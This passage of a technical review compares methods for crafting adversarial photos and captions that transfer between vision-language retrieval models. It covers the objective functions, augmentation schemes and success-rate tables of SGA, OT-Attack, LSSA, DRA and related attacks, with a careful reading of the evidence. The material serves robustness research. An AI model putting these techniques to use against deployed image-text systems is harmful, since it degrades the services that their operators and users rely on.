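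In a fused model, the attacker can also target the separate encoders, whose embeddings the model uses to choose the short list. Each transformer encoder outputs one vector per patch or word plus a summary vector for the whole input. When Zhang and colleagues tested independent attacks on ALBEF, attacking the full output of the separate encoders (66.40%) was about as effective as attacking the full output of the joint encoder (65.70%). Attacking only the joint encoder's summary vector was much less effective (35.90%).

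Co-Attack improved on the independent attack most on CLIP. In text retrieval on Flickr30K, it raised the R@1 score from 64.00% to 73.80% on CLIP-ViT, but only from 65.70% to 70.60% on ALBEF. In Zhang and colleagues' MSCOCO results for ALBEF, Co-Attack scored lower than the independent attack in text retrieval (58.84% against 60.54%), although they say it beats every baseline.

These percentages seem to use a different denominator from the ASR defined earlier. Every Flickr30K text-retrieval rate in the 2022 paper is a multiple of 0.1%, as it would be if the denominator were all 1,000 photos. For the independent attack on CLIP-ViT, Lu and colleagues report 79.75%, while Zhang and colleagues report 64.00%. The different denominators would explain most of this gap, because 79.75% of the 815 queries that CLIP-ViT answered correctly before the attack is 650 queries, or 65.0% of 1,000.

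### Transfer in the 2023 tests

Zhang and colleagues tested Co-Attack only on the model that supplied the gradient. Lu and colleagues tested whether it transfers. These are their text-retrieval rates at R@1 on Flickr30K, in per cent, with the black-box averages worked out from them:

| Surrogate | Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | Black-box average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | Sep-Attack | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 | 27.2 |
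| ALBEF | Co-Attack | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 | 21.3 |
| TCL | Sep-Attack | 20.13 | 84.72 | 31.29 | 33.33 | 28.3 |
| TCL | Co-Attack | 23.15 | 77.94 | 27.85 | 30.74 | 27.2 |
| CLIP-ViT | Sep-Attack | 9.59 | 11.38 | 79.75 | 30.78 | 17.3 |
| CLIP-ViT | Co-Attack | 10.57 | 11.94 | 93.25 | 32.52 | 18.3 |
| CLIP-CNN | Sep-Attack | 8.55 | 12.64 | 28.34 | 91.44 | 16.5 |
| CLIP-CNN | Co-Attack | 8.79 | 13.10 | 28.79 | 94.76 | 16.9 |

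With ALBEF as the surrogate, Co-Attack succeeds on 77.16% of queries to ALBEF but only 15.21% of queries to TCL. Its success rate is 11 points higher than Sep-Attack's on ALBEF but lower on all three other models. The difference on TCL could be sampling error, but the 7.6-point difference on CLIP-ViT is more than three standard errors.

The ALBEF rows don't establish that coordinating the two changes harms transfer, because Sep-Attack targets the summary vectors of the separate encoders there, while Co-Attack targets the joint encoder. The supplement by Lu and colleagues also reports a version of Sep-Attack that targets the joint encoder's full output, which scores 51.09% on ALBEF, 16.86% on TCL and 27.48% on CLIP-ViT. Compared with that version, Co-Attack scores 26 points higher on ALBEF, the surrogate, but slightly lower on the other models. Part of that loss comes from the captions. Co-Attack's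 altered captions alone cause 20.98% of CLIP-ViT's queries to fail, against 26.75% for Sep-Attack's, although both attacks should choose the word by the same rule, so some setting probably differed between the two runs.

The captions match better when TCL is the surrogate, and the comparison is cleaner. Sep-Attack aimed at the joint encoder scores 61.96% on TCL and 19.29% on ALBEF. Co-Attack scores about 78% and 23%, and barely beats Sep-Attack on the two CLIP models. Coordination therefore makes the attack much stronger on the surrogate but only slightly stronger on the other models.

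*Transform to Transfer* (2026) shows the same drop at higher rates. With ALBEF as the source model, Co-Attack scores 97.08% on ALBEF, 39.52% on TCL and 29.82% on CLIP-ViT. The paper probably uses an image budget larger than 2/255, since SGA scores 87.88% on TCL in the same table, nearly twice its 2023 rate.

### Borrowing momentum and input diversity

Researchers working on image classifiers had found the same problem years earlier. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked the classifier Inception-v3 and tested the resulting images on its successor, Inception-v4. A single large step fooled Inception-v3 72.3% of the time and Inception-v4 28.2% of the time. Ten small steps fooled Inception-v3 every time, but Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting. The extra steps exploit quirks of the attacked model's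 decision boundary that other models don't share.

Their fix is momentum. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(x^t)}{\left\|\nabla_x L(x^t)\right\|_1}.$$

The denominator, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step's gradient the same weight. With $\mu=1$, the best setting in the paper's tests, $g$ is the sum of all normalized gradients so far, and each step changes the pixels according to its sign. A direction that looks good at one step and bad at the next mostly cancels out. Accumulating gradients this way raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% and left the rate on Inception-v3 at 100%.

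Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, vary the image instead. Before each step, with a probability of one half, their attack enlarges the image to a random size and randomly pads the edges with zeros. A change that depends on exact pixel positions then no longer helps the attack. In their tests, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%, or to 63.9% with momentum added, again with no loss on Inception-v3.

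Lu and colleagues added each of these to the two retrieval attacks, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The rates are for text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30K, in per cent:

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 65.69 | 17.60 | 31.17 | 32.82 |
| with momentum | 58.81 | 16.02 | 23.07 | 26.56 |
| with input diversity | 56.41 | 16.75 | 24.17 | 25.54 |
| Co-Attack | 77.16 | 15.21 | 23.60 | 25.12 |
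| with momentum | 64.86 | 25.40 | 24.91 | 26.31 |
| with input diversity | 47.03 | 22.23 | 25.64 | 26.95 |

This time the add-ons make the attack much weaker on the surrogate, ALBEF. Momentum lowers Co-Attack's success rate there by 12 points, and input diversity lowers it by 30. On TCL they raise the rate by 10 and 7 points respectively, which are real improvements, but on the CLIP models the gains are only one or two points, no more than one standard error of the difference. With either add-on, Co-Attack's black-box average is about 25%, still below that of plain Sep-Attack.

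Neither add-on improves Sep-Attack. A third add-on, built for vision transformers, raised its rate on TCL from 17.60% to 18.44%, a gain of eight queries, and lowered its rates everywhere else.

The table is good evidence that momentum and input diversity don't help Sep-Attack, but weak evidence that they harm its transfer to CLIP, despite the large drops there. Both add-ons change only how the attack alters images. The captions alone broke 29.33% of CLIP-ViT's queries, so it is odd that adding the altered images lowers this to 23.07%. The altered images might cancel the caption changes, as in the beach example, or the two results might use different captions. In the supplement, text-only attacks from ALBEF score from 23.31% to 29.33% on CLIP-ViT, depending on which of ALBEF's outputs they target.

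The drop in success on the surrogate seems better supported, because Zhang and colleagues had already observed it. In their tests, momentum lowered the success rate of an image-only attack from 66.10% to 61.20% on ALBEF and from 56.20% to 48.10% on CLIP-ViT. The perturbation limit probably explains why the classifier papers reported no such drop. They allowed changes of 15/255 or 16/255, at which the plain attack already succeeded almost every time, so an attack could weaken somewhat and still succeed as often. A limit of 2/255 leaves no such margin. A pixel value can also reach that limit within four steps, and momentum's running total is then slow to change sign when the value should move back.

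### One pair and one model

Lu and colleagues conclude that the guidance is too narrow. Sep-Attack does not use the link between image and caption. Co-Attack uses it for only one caption at a time, which they argue fits the altered image too closely to the surrogate's particular way of matching images with text.

Lu and colleagues support this with results for single captions. Among the images that no longer matched the attacked caption in ALBEF, they counted how many also failed to match it in TCL. For Co-Attack, this was 40.51%, compared with the 15.21% of queries on which the attack succeeds overall. They read this as a sign that the attack transfers fairly well against the caption it targeted. The comparison is hard to interpret because they don't define "match" precisely or give the rate for unaltered images. If a match means ranking first, at least four of a photo's five captions fail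 to match without any attack.

The Sep-Attack results also fit this diagnosis poorly. Sep-Attack changes the image without using a caption, yet it transfers better from ALBEF than Co-Attack does. If more caption guidance always improved transfer, it would transfer worse. Differences in the captions and in the targeted outputs may explain this result, but the 2023 tests don't separate these causes.

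The narrower claim that using one pair makes the attack specific to the surrogate fits the numbers better. When the loss contains a single caption, PGD can make any pixel change that moves the image away from that caption in ALBEF, including changes that have little effect in TCL or CLIP. After ten steps, the attack scores high on ALBEF, but in the target model the altered photo often remains close to one of its other four captions, and the search succeeds if it finds any one of them.

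## Attacks guided by several captions and transformed images

Lu and colleagues designed the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) to address a weakness they saw in Co-Attack, which moves a photo away from only one of its five captions. SGA moves the photo away from all five and computes the change on several resized copies of the photo. Many later attacks keep this design but transform the copies differently or change how each copy is paired with the captions.

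### Captions that still match on the target

To find out why attacks fail to transfer, Lu and colleagues collected the altered photos that no longer matched any of their own captions in ALBEF. They then counted how many of these photos matched one of their captions in the target model, leaving out the caption that had guided the attack. The last three columns are shares of the photos counted in the first, in per cent:

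| Attack | No caption matches on ALBEF | Another caption matches on TCL | Another caption matches on CLIP-ViT | Another caption matches on CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep-Attack | 74.60 | 46.78 | 41.69 | 41.82 |
| Co-Attack | 80.60 | 50.50 | 40.82 | 42.93 |
| SGA | 97.20 | 28.91 | 34.67 | 38.58 |

TCL matched half of the photos that Co-Attack had used successfully against ALBEF to another of their own captions. For SGA, the share was 28.91%.

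For example, suppose a photo's embedding lies at 30°, its own captions at 20° and 40°, and an unrelated caption at 65°. An attack guided only by the caption at 20° turns the photo away from it to 55°, where the unrelated caption is closest, so the attack succeeds on the surrogate. If the same pixel changes turn the photo by only 10° in the target model, it lands at 40°, exactly on its other caption, so the attack fails. In two dimensions, the photo can't move away from one of these captions without first approaching the other. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions has directions that lead away from all five captions at once, but a loss that uses only one caption doesn't steer the attack toward them.

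The caption ranks in ALBEF fit this explanation. Co-Attack pushed a photo's lowest-ranked caption down to around rank 2,400, slightly further than Sep-Attack had. But it left the highest-ranked caption, which determines whether the search succeeds, at around 600.

The 50.50% probably overstates how many transfers fail because of the other captions alone. Lu and colleagues found that 59.49% of the Co-Attack photos that had escaped the guiding caption in ALBEF still matched it in TCL. If both counts cover the same 1,000 test photos, at least 44 of the 407 photos behind the 50.50% also matched the guiding caption, so those attacks would have failed even without the other captions. The improvement is also smaller on the two CLIP models, where SGA lowers the share by four to six points compared with Co-Attack.

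### SGA's three stages

SGA starts from a photo $v$ and its captions $t_1,\dots,t_M$, where $M$ is usually five. An attacker who has only the photo would have to write the captions first.

In the first stage, SGA changes one word in each caption. BERT-Attack supplies the candidate words, and SGA keeps the version that is least similar to the clean photo:

$$t_i'=\arg\max_{t_i'}\left[-\cos\left(E_T(t_i'),E_I(v)\right)\right].$$

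The second stage alters the photo. Let $g(v',s)$ be the altered photo resized by the factor $s$, and let $S$ be the set of factors 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. SGA looks for

$$v'=\arg\max_{v'}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s\in S}\cos\left(E_T(t_i'),E_I(g(v',s))\right)\right].$$

With five captions and five sizes, this adds up 25 similarities. SGA lowers the sum with ten PGD steps, within the usual budget of 2/255. It also adds random noise to the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. That is far more than the budget allows, but the noise is only in the copies SGA uses to compute the gradient, not in the finished photo.

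The third stage returns to the original captions and again changes one word in each, this time to make the caption as dissimilar as possible from the altered photo:

$$t'=\arg\max_{t'}\left[-\cos\left(E_T(t'),E_I(v')\right)\right].$$

SGA uses the captions from the first stage only to guide the attack on the photo, then discards them. The target model receives the photo from the second stage and the captions from the third.

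In the second stage, the double sum can be split into two factors. If $u_i$ is the embedding of caption $i$ scaled to length 1, and $w_s$ is the same for the copy with factor $s$, the loss equals

$$-\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_s w_s\Big).$$

SGA's loss depends on the captions only through the sum of their vectors, so the attack in effect pushes the photo away from one average caption. Lowering one caption's similarity by 0.5 changes the loss as much as lowering all five by 0.1. These outcomes are very different for a text-retrieval query, because the attack fails if even one of the captions still ranks first.

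### Why transformed copies should help

Part of the surrogate's gradient reflects what most image-text models respond to, such as the outline of a dog. The rest depends on the surrogate's own weights and on exactly where each pixel falls in its grid of patches. As with Xie and colleagues' input diversity, resizing the photo makes it harder for the attack to rely on exact pixel positions. Liu, Zhou and He (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, compare this to training, where more varied data helps a model generalise.

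A simple calculation shows why the benefit should level off. Suppose the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate varies from copy to copy with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two copies have correlation $\rho$. Averaging over $n$ copies leaves a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five copies reduce the variance to 60% of its original value and twenty copies to 52.5%. No number of copies can reduce it below 50%, because all of them pass through the same surrogate. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so the formula is a rough guide at best. It still suggests improving an attack by using more copies, until adding them makes little difference, or by using copies that differ more from one another.

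However, if a transformation is so strong that the copy no longer looks like the photo, the copy's gradient may be of little use for attacking the photo.

### What the sizes and captions contribute

On Flickr30K with ALBEF as the surrogate, SGA has a text-retrieval success rate of 45.42% on TCL, about three times Co-Attack's 15.21%. It also does better on ALBEF, with 97.24% against 77.16%. Part of the improvement on TCL comes from the photos. When Lu and colleagues attacked only the photos and left the captions unchanged, Co-Attack succeeded on 4.64% of TCL's queries and SGA on 21.18%.

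The evidence for SGA is weaker on CLIP. SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT is 33.38%, well above Co-Attack's 23.60% but only two points above Sep-Attack's 31.17%. The gap with Sep-Attack is 18 queries, less than one unpaired standard error. In image retrieval, SGA scores slightly lower than Sep-Attack, 44.16% against 45.23%.

SGA beats Sep-Attack on MSCOCO, but the size of its lead differs between two papers. For text retrieval on CLIP-ViT, Lu and colleagues report 57.06% for SGA and 44.03% for Sep-Attack, a lead of 13 points. He, Jia and colleagues (2023) reran both attacks in *SA-Attack* and got 57.92% and 54.25%, a lead of almost four points, which is still more than two unpaired standard errors on this larger test set. SGA barely changed, while Sep-Attack gained ten points. BERT-Attack on its own also rose, from 44.94% to 53.22%, so the difference probably comes from the captions.

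Lu and colleagues also varied the number of sizes and captions. These are the text-retrieval rates from ALBEF to TCL on Flickr30K, in per cent:

| Sizes | Captions | R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 5 | 34.04 | 8.62 |
| 3 (0.75 to 1.25) | 5 | 44.57 | 14.63 |
| 5 (0.5 to 1.5) | 5 | 45.94 | 16.13 |
| 7 (0.25 to 1.75) | 5 | 44.15 | 16.13 |
| 5 (0.5 to 1.5) | 1 | 40.04 | 12.53 |
| 5 (0.5 to 1.5) | 2 | 45.52 | 15.13 |
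| 5 (0.5 to 1.5) | 3 | 45.84 | 15.43 |

The extra image sizes add about 12 points at R@1, and the extra captions add about six. This is a little surprising, because the failure analysis was about captions. With a single caption, SGA still reaches 40.04%, far above Co-Attack, so most of its advantage must come from something other than the number of captions.

The extra image sizes don't explain all of the advantage either, since SGA scores 34.04% with the original size alone. SGA also works on the embeddings from ALBEF's separate encoders, while Co-Attack targets the joint encoder. Another difference is that SGA chooses its final captions after altering the photo.

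The gains from adding captions and image sizes both level off quickly. Two captions do almost as well as five, and three sizes do almost as well as five. With seven sizes, the attack succeeds on 17 fewer queries at R@1 than with five, which could be chance. In *OT-Attack*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern when they gave SGA between one and nine copies. Its success rate from ALBEF to TCL rose at first and then fell, and they concluded that too many copies make the attack overfit to the surrogate.

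### Separate changes to images and captions

Apart from adding noise, SGA changes only the size of its photos, and it changes only the replaced word in its captions. SA-Attack keeps SGA's three stages but adds one kind of variation to the photos and another to the captions.

Before altering the photo, SA-Attack makes extra versions of the captions with Easy Data Augmentation, which replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. For example, "a dog runs on a beach" might become "a dog runs on beach". The attack makes four versions of the clean caption and four of the altered one from the first stage, then moves the photo away from all eight and from the clean caption itself. It still resizes the photo as SGA does.

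Before choosing the final captions, SA-Attack makes four extra versions of the clean photo and four of the altered one. It makes each version by cutting the photo into blocks and applying a separate random transformation to each block, such as a shift, flip, rotation or added noise. It then picks the replacement word that moves the caption furthest from these eight versions and the clean photo. The extra versions don't count against the perturbation budget because the target model never receives them.

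SA-Attack's improvement over SGA is small. From ALBEF to TCL, its text-retrieval rate is 48.16%, compared with 46.05% for SGA in the same paper, a difference of 20 queries. On CLIP-ViT, the rates are 35.34% and 32.88%. Neither difference is convincing alone, but SA-Attack beats SGA in all twelve black-box combinations on Flickr30K. Its clearest lead is from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, with 45.72% against 39.59%. He and colleagues describe improvements on every metric, but SA-Attack does slightly worse than SGA in several white-box tests, including 96.56% against 97.29% on ALBEF.

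More versions didn't help here either. When He and colleagues raised the number of photo versions from four to eight and then twelve, the rate on TCL fell from 48.16% to 47.84% and then 46.47%. With more caption versions, it stayed at about 48%.

### Matching copies to captions

OT-Attack changes how the loss combines the similarities. Han and colleagues object to SGA's averaging because a transformed copy may fit some captions much better than others. For example, an enlarged copy might emphasise a man's hat and so fit a caption that mentions it. Averaging over all pairs gives that strong match no more weight than a weak one.

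Their alternative comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving goods at the lowest total cost. Each copy of the photo supplies a fixed amount, each caption receives a fixed amount, and moving a unit from copy $i$ to caption $j$ costs

$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(E_I(v_i),E_T(t_j)\right).$$

A transport plan $T$ specifies how much mass moves from each copy to each caption. OT-Attack finds the plan with the lowest total transport cost, then changes the photo to increase that plan's cost.

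Take two copies and two captions, with these costs:

| | Caption about the hat | Caption about the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Copy 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Let each copy supply one half and each caption receive one half. The cheapest plan sends copy 1 to the hat caption and copy 2 to the dog caption, for a total of

$$0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.3=0.25.$$

The opposite pairing would cost 0.65. SGA's loss corresponds to the plain average of the four costs, 0.45.

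Suppose a pixel change raises the cost between copy 1 and the dog caption from 0.7 to 0.9. The average rises to 0.50, which is an improvement under SGA's objective. The lowest-cost plan still totals 0.25 because it doesn't use that pair. To raise the transport cost, the attack has to weaken the match between copy 1 and the hat caption or the one between copy 2 and the dog caption. These are the matches most likely to let the search still succeed. Since the plan must give every caption its share, the attack has to take all the captions into account.

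Finding the exact plan at every step would be slow, so Han and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds a slightly blurred one. It starts from the matrix

$$K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}$$

and rescales its rows and columns in turn until they have the required sums. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the blur. In the example, $\lambda=0.1$ puts 98% of the goods on the two good matches and $\lambda=1$ only 60%. As $\lambda$ grows, the plan spreads evenly over all pairs and the cost approaches the plain average. SGA's loss is therefore a limiting case of OT-Attack's.

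Compared with SGA, OT-Attack raises the text-retrieval rate from ALBEF to TCL from 45.42% to 52.37%, and on CLIP-CNN from 34.93% to 42.33%. On CLIP-ViT it gains only one and a half points. But the two methods also use different copies of the photo. OT-Attack uses six sizes, including a doubled one, and flips the photo horizontally, while SGA uses its usual five sizes without flips. Han and colleagues chose the larger set because they had found that it makes SGA overfit. That is a reasonable test of whether OT-Attack tolerates more copies, but it doesn't show how much of the seven-point gain on TCL comes from the matching and how much from the flips and the extra size.

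### Shuffling part of the photo

The Local Shuffle and Sample-based Attack (LSSA), which Liu, Zhou and He introduced, uses copies that differ more from the original. It picks a region half as high and half as wide as the photo, cuts it into four equal blocks and puts them back in random order, leaving the rest of the photo unchanged. In ALBEF's 384-pixel photos, each block is 96 pixels wide, or six patches. If the region lines up with the patch grid, the encoder receives the same patches, with some in new places.

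The idea comes from a defence. Earlier researchers had shuffled blocks across whole images to make classifiers more robust. Liu and colleagues tried both versions on top of SGA, with ALBEF as the surrogate. The text-retrieval rates at R@1 on Flickr30K are, in per cent:

| Copies | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 97.24 | 44.68 | 33.25 | 35.38 |
| Whole photo shuffled | 91.97 | 48.26 | 34.87 | 38.85 |
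| One region shuffled | 96.45 | 56.16 | 35.95 | 40.38 |

Shuffling the whole photo improves transfer a little but weakens the attack on ALBEF by five points. Shuffling only one region weakens it by less than a point on ALBEF and strengthens it by more than 11 on TCL. Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval depends on where things are in the picture, so a complete shuffle destroys information the attack needs. A caption such as "a man stands behind a car" describes where the man is relative to the car as well as naming both.

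At each step, LSSA makes 20 shuffled copies, scales their gradients to the same length and averages them. It adds the result to a running total, as in the momentum method from image classification. It skips SGA's first stage and moves the photo away from the clean captions.

To choose the altered caption $t'$, LSSA considers both the clean photo $v$ and $M=20$ random points $v_m$ close to the altered photo:

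$$t'=\arg\max_{t'}\left[\lambda J(v,t')+\frac{1-\lambda}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}J(v_m,t')\right].$$

Here $J$ is a loss that grows as photo and caption become less similar, and $\lambda$ is a weight, unrelated to the blur in OT-Attack. The best weight in the paper's tests was 0.5. Including the clean photo makes sense for transfer because the pixel changes may have little effect in the target model. The altered photo would then stay close to the clean one, and a caption chosen only to avoid the altered photo's position in the surrogate may still match the photo in the target.

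The complete attack scores 59.43% on TCL, nearly 15 points more than SGA in the same paper. On CLIP-ViT it scores 36.32%, about three points more than SGA's 33.25%.

The shuffling may contribute less than the table suggests. When Liu and colleagues removed it from the complete attack, the text-retrieval rate on TCL fell by only 4.69 points, to about 54.7%, which is still ten points above SGA. The rest of the gain must come from the momentum, the sampled photos and the missing first stage, or their effects overlap with that of the shuffling. Momentum plausibly contributes, since it had already raised Co-Attack's rate on TCL by ten points in Lu and colleagues' tests.

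LSSA's gains stop growing at about 20 copies, later than with SGA's resized copies, as one would expect if shuffled copies resemble each other less. But four blocks can be arranged in only 24 ways, one of which leaves the photo unchanged, so the number of new copies is also limited.

Liu, Ouyang and Cui (2025) also argue in *GLEAM* that earlier attacks either vary the input too little or damage the photo's overall structure. Their attack combines global and local transformations.

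### Choosing the transformations automatically

All these attacks use transformations fixed in advance. *Transform to Transfer*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, identifies this as a limitation and proposes TTA, an attack that learns which combination of transformations to apply. In terms of the earlier calculation, a good combination would produce copies that share fewer of the surrogate's peculiarities but still show the same scene.

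The paper compares TTA with SGA and LSSA at an image budget of 8/255, four times the usual one. It still replaces only one word per caption. These are the text-retrieval rates from ALBEF on Flickr30K, as *Transform to Transfer* reports them, in per cent:

| Attack | TCL, R@1 | TCL, R@10 | CLIP-ViT, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 87.88 | 71.84 | 36.69 | 14.13 |
| LSSA | 96.21 | 89.78 | 53.25 | 25.81 |
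| TTA | 99.89 | 99.20 | 92.27 | 78.66 |

On TCL, there is almost no room left for improvement at R@1. TTA and LSSA differ much more on CLIP-ViT, where TTA breaks 92.27% of the queries and in most cases pushes all five captions out of the top ten. LSSA pushes all five out for only a quarter of the queries. These results are for complete attacks, so they don't show how much of TTA's lead comes from learning the transformations.

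The larger image budget helps SGA a lot on TCL but adds only about three points on CLIP-ViT, where SGA relies mostly on its altered captions. At this budget, LSSA and TTA improve on SGA on CLIP-ViT by much more than the earlier attacks did at 2/255. The augmentation methods may therefore differ little on CLIP at 2/255 partly because no altered photo can have much effect on CLIP at that budget.

Even TTA depends on the surrogate. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate, its text-retrieval rate on ALBEF is 55.16%, compared with 31.39% for LSSA. When ALBEF is the surrogate and CLIP-CNN the target, TTA reaches 93.36%.

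## Sampling images and gradients along the optimisation path

A ten-step attack produces ten altered versions of a photo, but PGD measures each gradient only at the latest version. SGA also makes its resized copies from the latest version. That image has been updated with more of the surrogate's gradients than any other, so a gradient measured there may reflect quirks that other models don't share. DRA, SA-AET and RAO therefore use more of the path. Momentum does too, but these methods also measure new gradients at points the ordinary attack never reaches.

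### DRA's triangle

In *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) built DRA on SGA. With an image budget of 8/255, SGA broke 99.9% of ALBEF's text-retrieval queries but only 36.69% of CLIP-ViT's. They attribute this gap to overfitting to the surrogate, and note that the clean photo is the only image on the path produced without using the surrogate.

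After an opening step taken from SGA, each step of DRA uses the clean photo $v$, the previous altered photo $v'_{i-1}$ and the current one $v'_i$. These are the corners of a triangle, and DRA samples five points inside it:

$$e=w_0v+w_1v'_{i-1}+w_2v'_i,\qquad w_0+w_1+w_2=1.$$

All three images show the same scene, and the weights sum to one, so the scene keeps its full strength in the mixture. Only the adversarial change varies. Here is one sample for two pixel values, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7:

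| Image | Weight | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 120 | 80 |
| Previous | 0.2 | 121 | 79 |
| Current | 0.7 | 121.5 | 79.5 |
| Sample | | 121.25 | 79.45 |

The sample's first value is $0.1\times120+0.2\times121+0.7\times121.5=121.25$. DRA measures the gradient at the sample but applies the step to the current image. If the step size is 0.5 and the gradient's sign is positive for the first value and negative for the second, the current image's values become 122 and 79.

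DRA chooses one of its five samples by computing a trial step from each, adding each step separately to the current image, and checking which result is least similar to the caption. Suppose the current similarity is 0.45 and the five trial steps lower it to 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.39. DRA keeps the third sample, makes resized and noisy copies of it as SGA does, and computes the real step from those copies.

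DRA picks the sample whose trial step does the most damage on the surrogate, which is somewhat at odds with the diagnosis of overfitting. Gao and colleagues' ablation removes sampling altogether, so it doesn't show whether picking the most damaging sample transfers better than picking one at random.

Gao and colleagues also recorded the weights of the chosen samples. The current image typically had more than 60% of the weight, but never more than 85%. The clean photo had about 5–15%, and the previous image had 5–25%. So DRA usually measures its gradient fairly close to where SGA would.

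The number of samples made little difference. With three to seven samples, the text-retrieval rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT stayed between 45.40% and 46.26%, a difference of seven queries.

### Captions that avoid three images

SGA compares its final captions only with the finished adversarial photo. DRA also includes the clean photo, as LSSA later did, and the altered photo from the step before. With $t'$ as the candidate caption and $v'_T$ and $v'_{T-1}$ as the last two altered photos, it chooses

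$$t'=\arg\max_{t'}\left[0.6\,J(v,t')+0.2\,J(v'_T,t')+0.2\,J(v'_{T-1},t')\right],$$

where $J$ again measures dissimilarity.

The clean photo's weight matters mostly for CLIP. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the text-retrieval rate on CLIP-ViT from about 42% to 46.26%, while the rate on TCL stayed between 89.67% and 91.57% at every setting. In the ablation, removing the image sampling hurt DRA more on TCL. Removing the extra caption terms hurt it more on the CLIP models, so much of its advantage there comes from better-chosen words.

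Gao and colleagues chose these weights by testing on the same three target models and Flickr30K photos that they used in their main comparison. An attacker facing an unknown service couldn't tune the weights this way. The tuning can't explain the whole improvement, though, since even the worst setting scored 41.72% on CLIP-ViT, five points above SGA.

### SA-AET moves the samples towards the clean photo

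Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, extended DRA into SA-AET. They divided the triangle into six smaller ones, one for each possible order of the three weights, and sampled from each in turn. Transfer from ALBEF was best with

$$w_0>w_1>w_2,$$

where the clean photo has the largest weight and the current image the smallest. It was worst when the previous image had the largest weight and the clean photo the smallest.

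In the winning region, the clean photo always has more than a third of the weight. If the samples are spread evenly over it, the average weights are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two pixel values from the example would be 120.45 and 79.65, much closer to the clean 120 and 80 than before.

That is nearly the opposite of the samples DRA chose, which gave most of the weight to the current image. Samples near that end of the triangle produced the steps that damaged the surrogate most, but samples near the other end transferred best. DRA's algorithm doesn't specify how to draw the weights, so the samples it chose from may already have been close to the current image. Still, the contrast suggests that damage to the surrogate is a poor guide to which samples transfer. SA-AET also uses this damage to choose among its five samples, but only after restricting where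 they can lie.

### A projection built from captions

SA-AET also projects the embeddings into a subspace built from captions. Jia and colleagues argue that an image embedding contains a lot of information unrelated to text, and that this distorts the similarities the attack uses. The projection is meant to remove that information.

First, the attack embeds a random 40% of the test captions, about 2,000 for Flickr30K. It then uses singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that span the caption vectors. The attack uses these directions to build a matrix $P$ that keeps the part of a vector inside the captions' subspace and removes the rest. It multiplies both the image embedding $f$ and the caption embedding $u$ by $P$, and uses the dot product of the results as its similarity score.

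As written, this shouldn't change anything. Suppose all the caption vectors lie flat on a floor, so that their third coordinate is zero. An image at (3, 4, 12) and a caption at (1, 2, 0) have a dot product of 11. Projecting the image onto the floor gives (3, 4, 0), and the dot product is still 11. In general,

$$(Pf)\cdot(Pu)=f\cdot(Pu)=f\cdot u$$

for any caption $u$ in the subspace. The removed part of the image never contributed to the dot product in the first place.

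The projection may not remove anything, because ALBEF's embeddings have 256 dimensions and 2,000 varied captions would almost certainly span all of them. It can have an effect if the code keeps only the strongest directions, but the published formula includes no such cut-off.

The reported gain is modest. Adding the projection to DRA raised the text-retrieval rate from 91.57% to 94.84% on TCL and from 46.26% to 49.08% on CLIP-ViT. The difference is nearly three unpaired standard errors on TCL but only about one on CLIP-ViT. Using from 10% to 100% of the captions gave similar results with no clear trend. The captions came from the gallery under attack. An outside collection would probably work as well, but the tests didn't include one.

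The complete SA-AET reaches 55.58% on CLIP-ViT, so keeping the samples near the clean photo probably contributes more than the projection does. SA-AET also leads on MSCOCO, where the rates from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT are 63.72% for SGA, 69.25% for DRA and 76.57% for SA-AET.

### RAO combines stored gradients

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, store gradients instead of mixing images. Their attack, RAO, pushes randomly transformed copies of a photo away from its own captions and towards altered captions of other photos. At each step it measures the gradient at the current image and adds it to a list. By step $k$ the list contains $k$ gradients, $g_1$ to $g_k$, and RAO mixes them into new directions:

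$$\hat g=\sum_{q=1}^{k}\mu_q g_q,\qquad \sum_{q=1}^{k}\mu_q=1.$$

RAO draws ten sets of random weights at each step, five from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and five from a normal distribution centred on zero, which can produce negative weights. It then rescales each set to sum to one. With two stored gradients, uniform draws of 0.2 and 0.6 become weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which give a direction between the two gradients. Normal draws of 1.2 and −0.4 become 1.5 and −0.5, which give a direction outside them. If the normal draws nearly cancel, the rescaled weights can be very large, as when 1.0 and −0.9 become 10 and −9.

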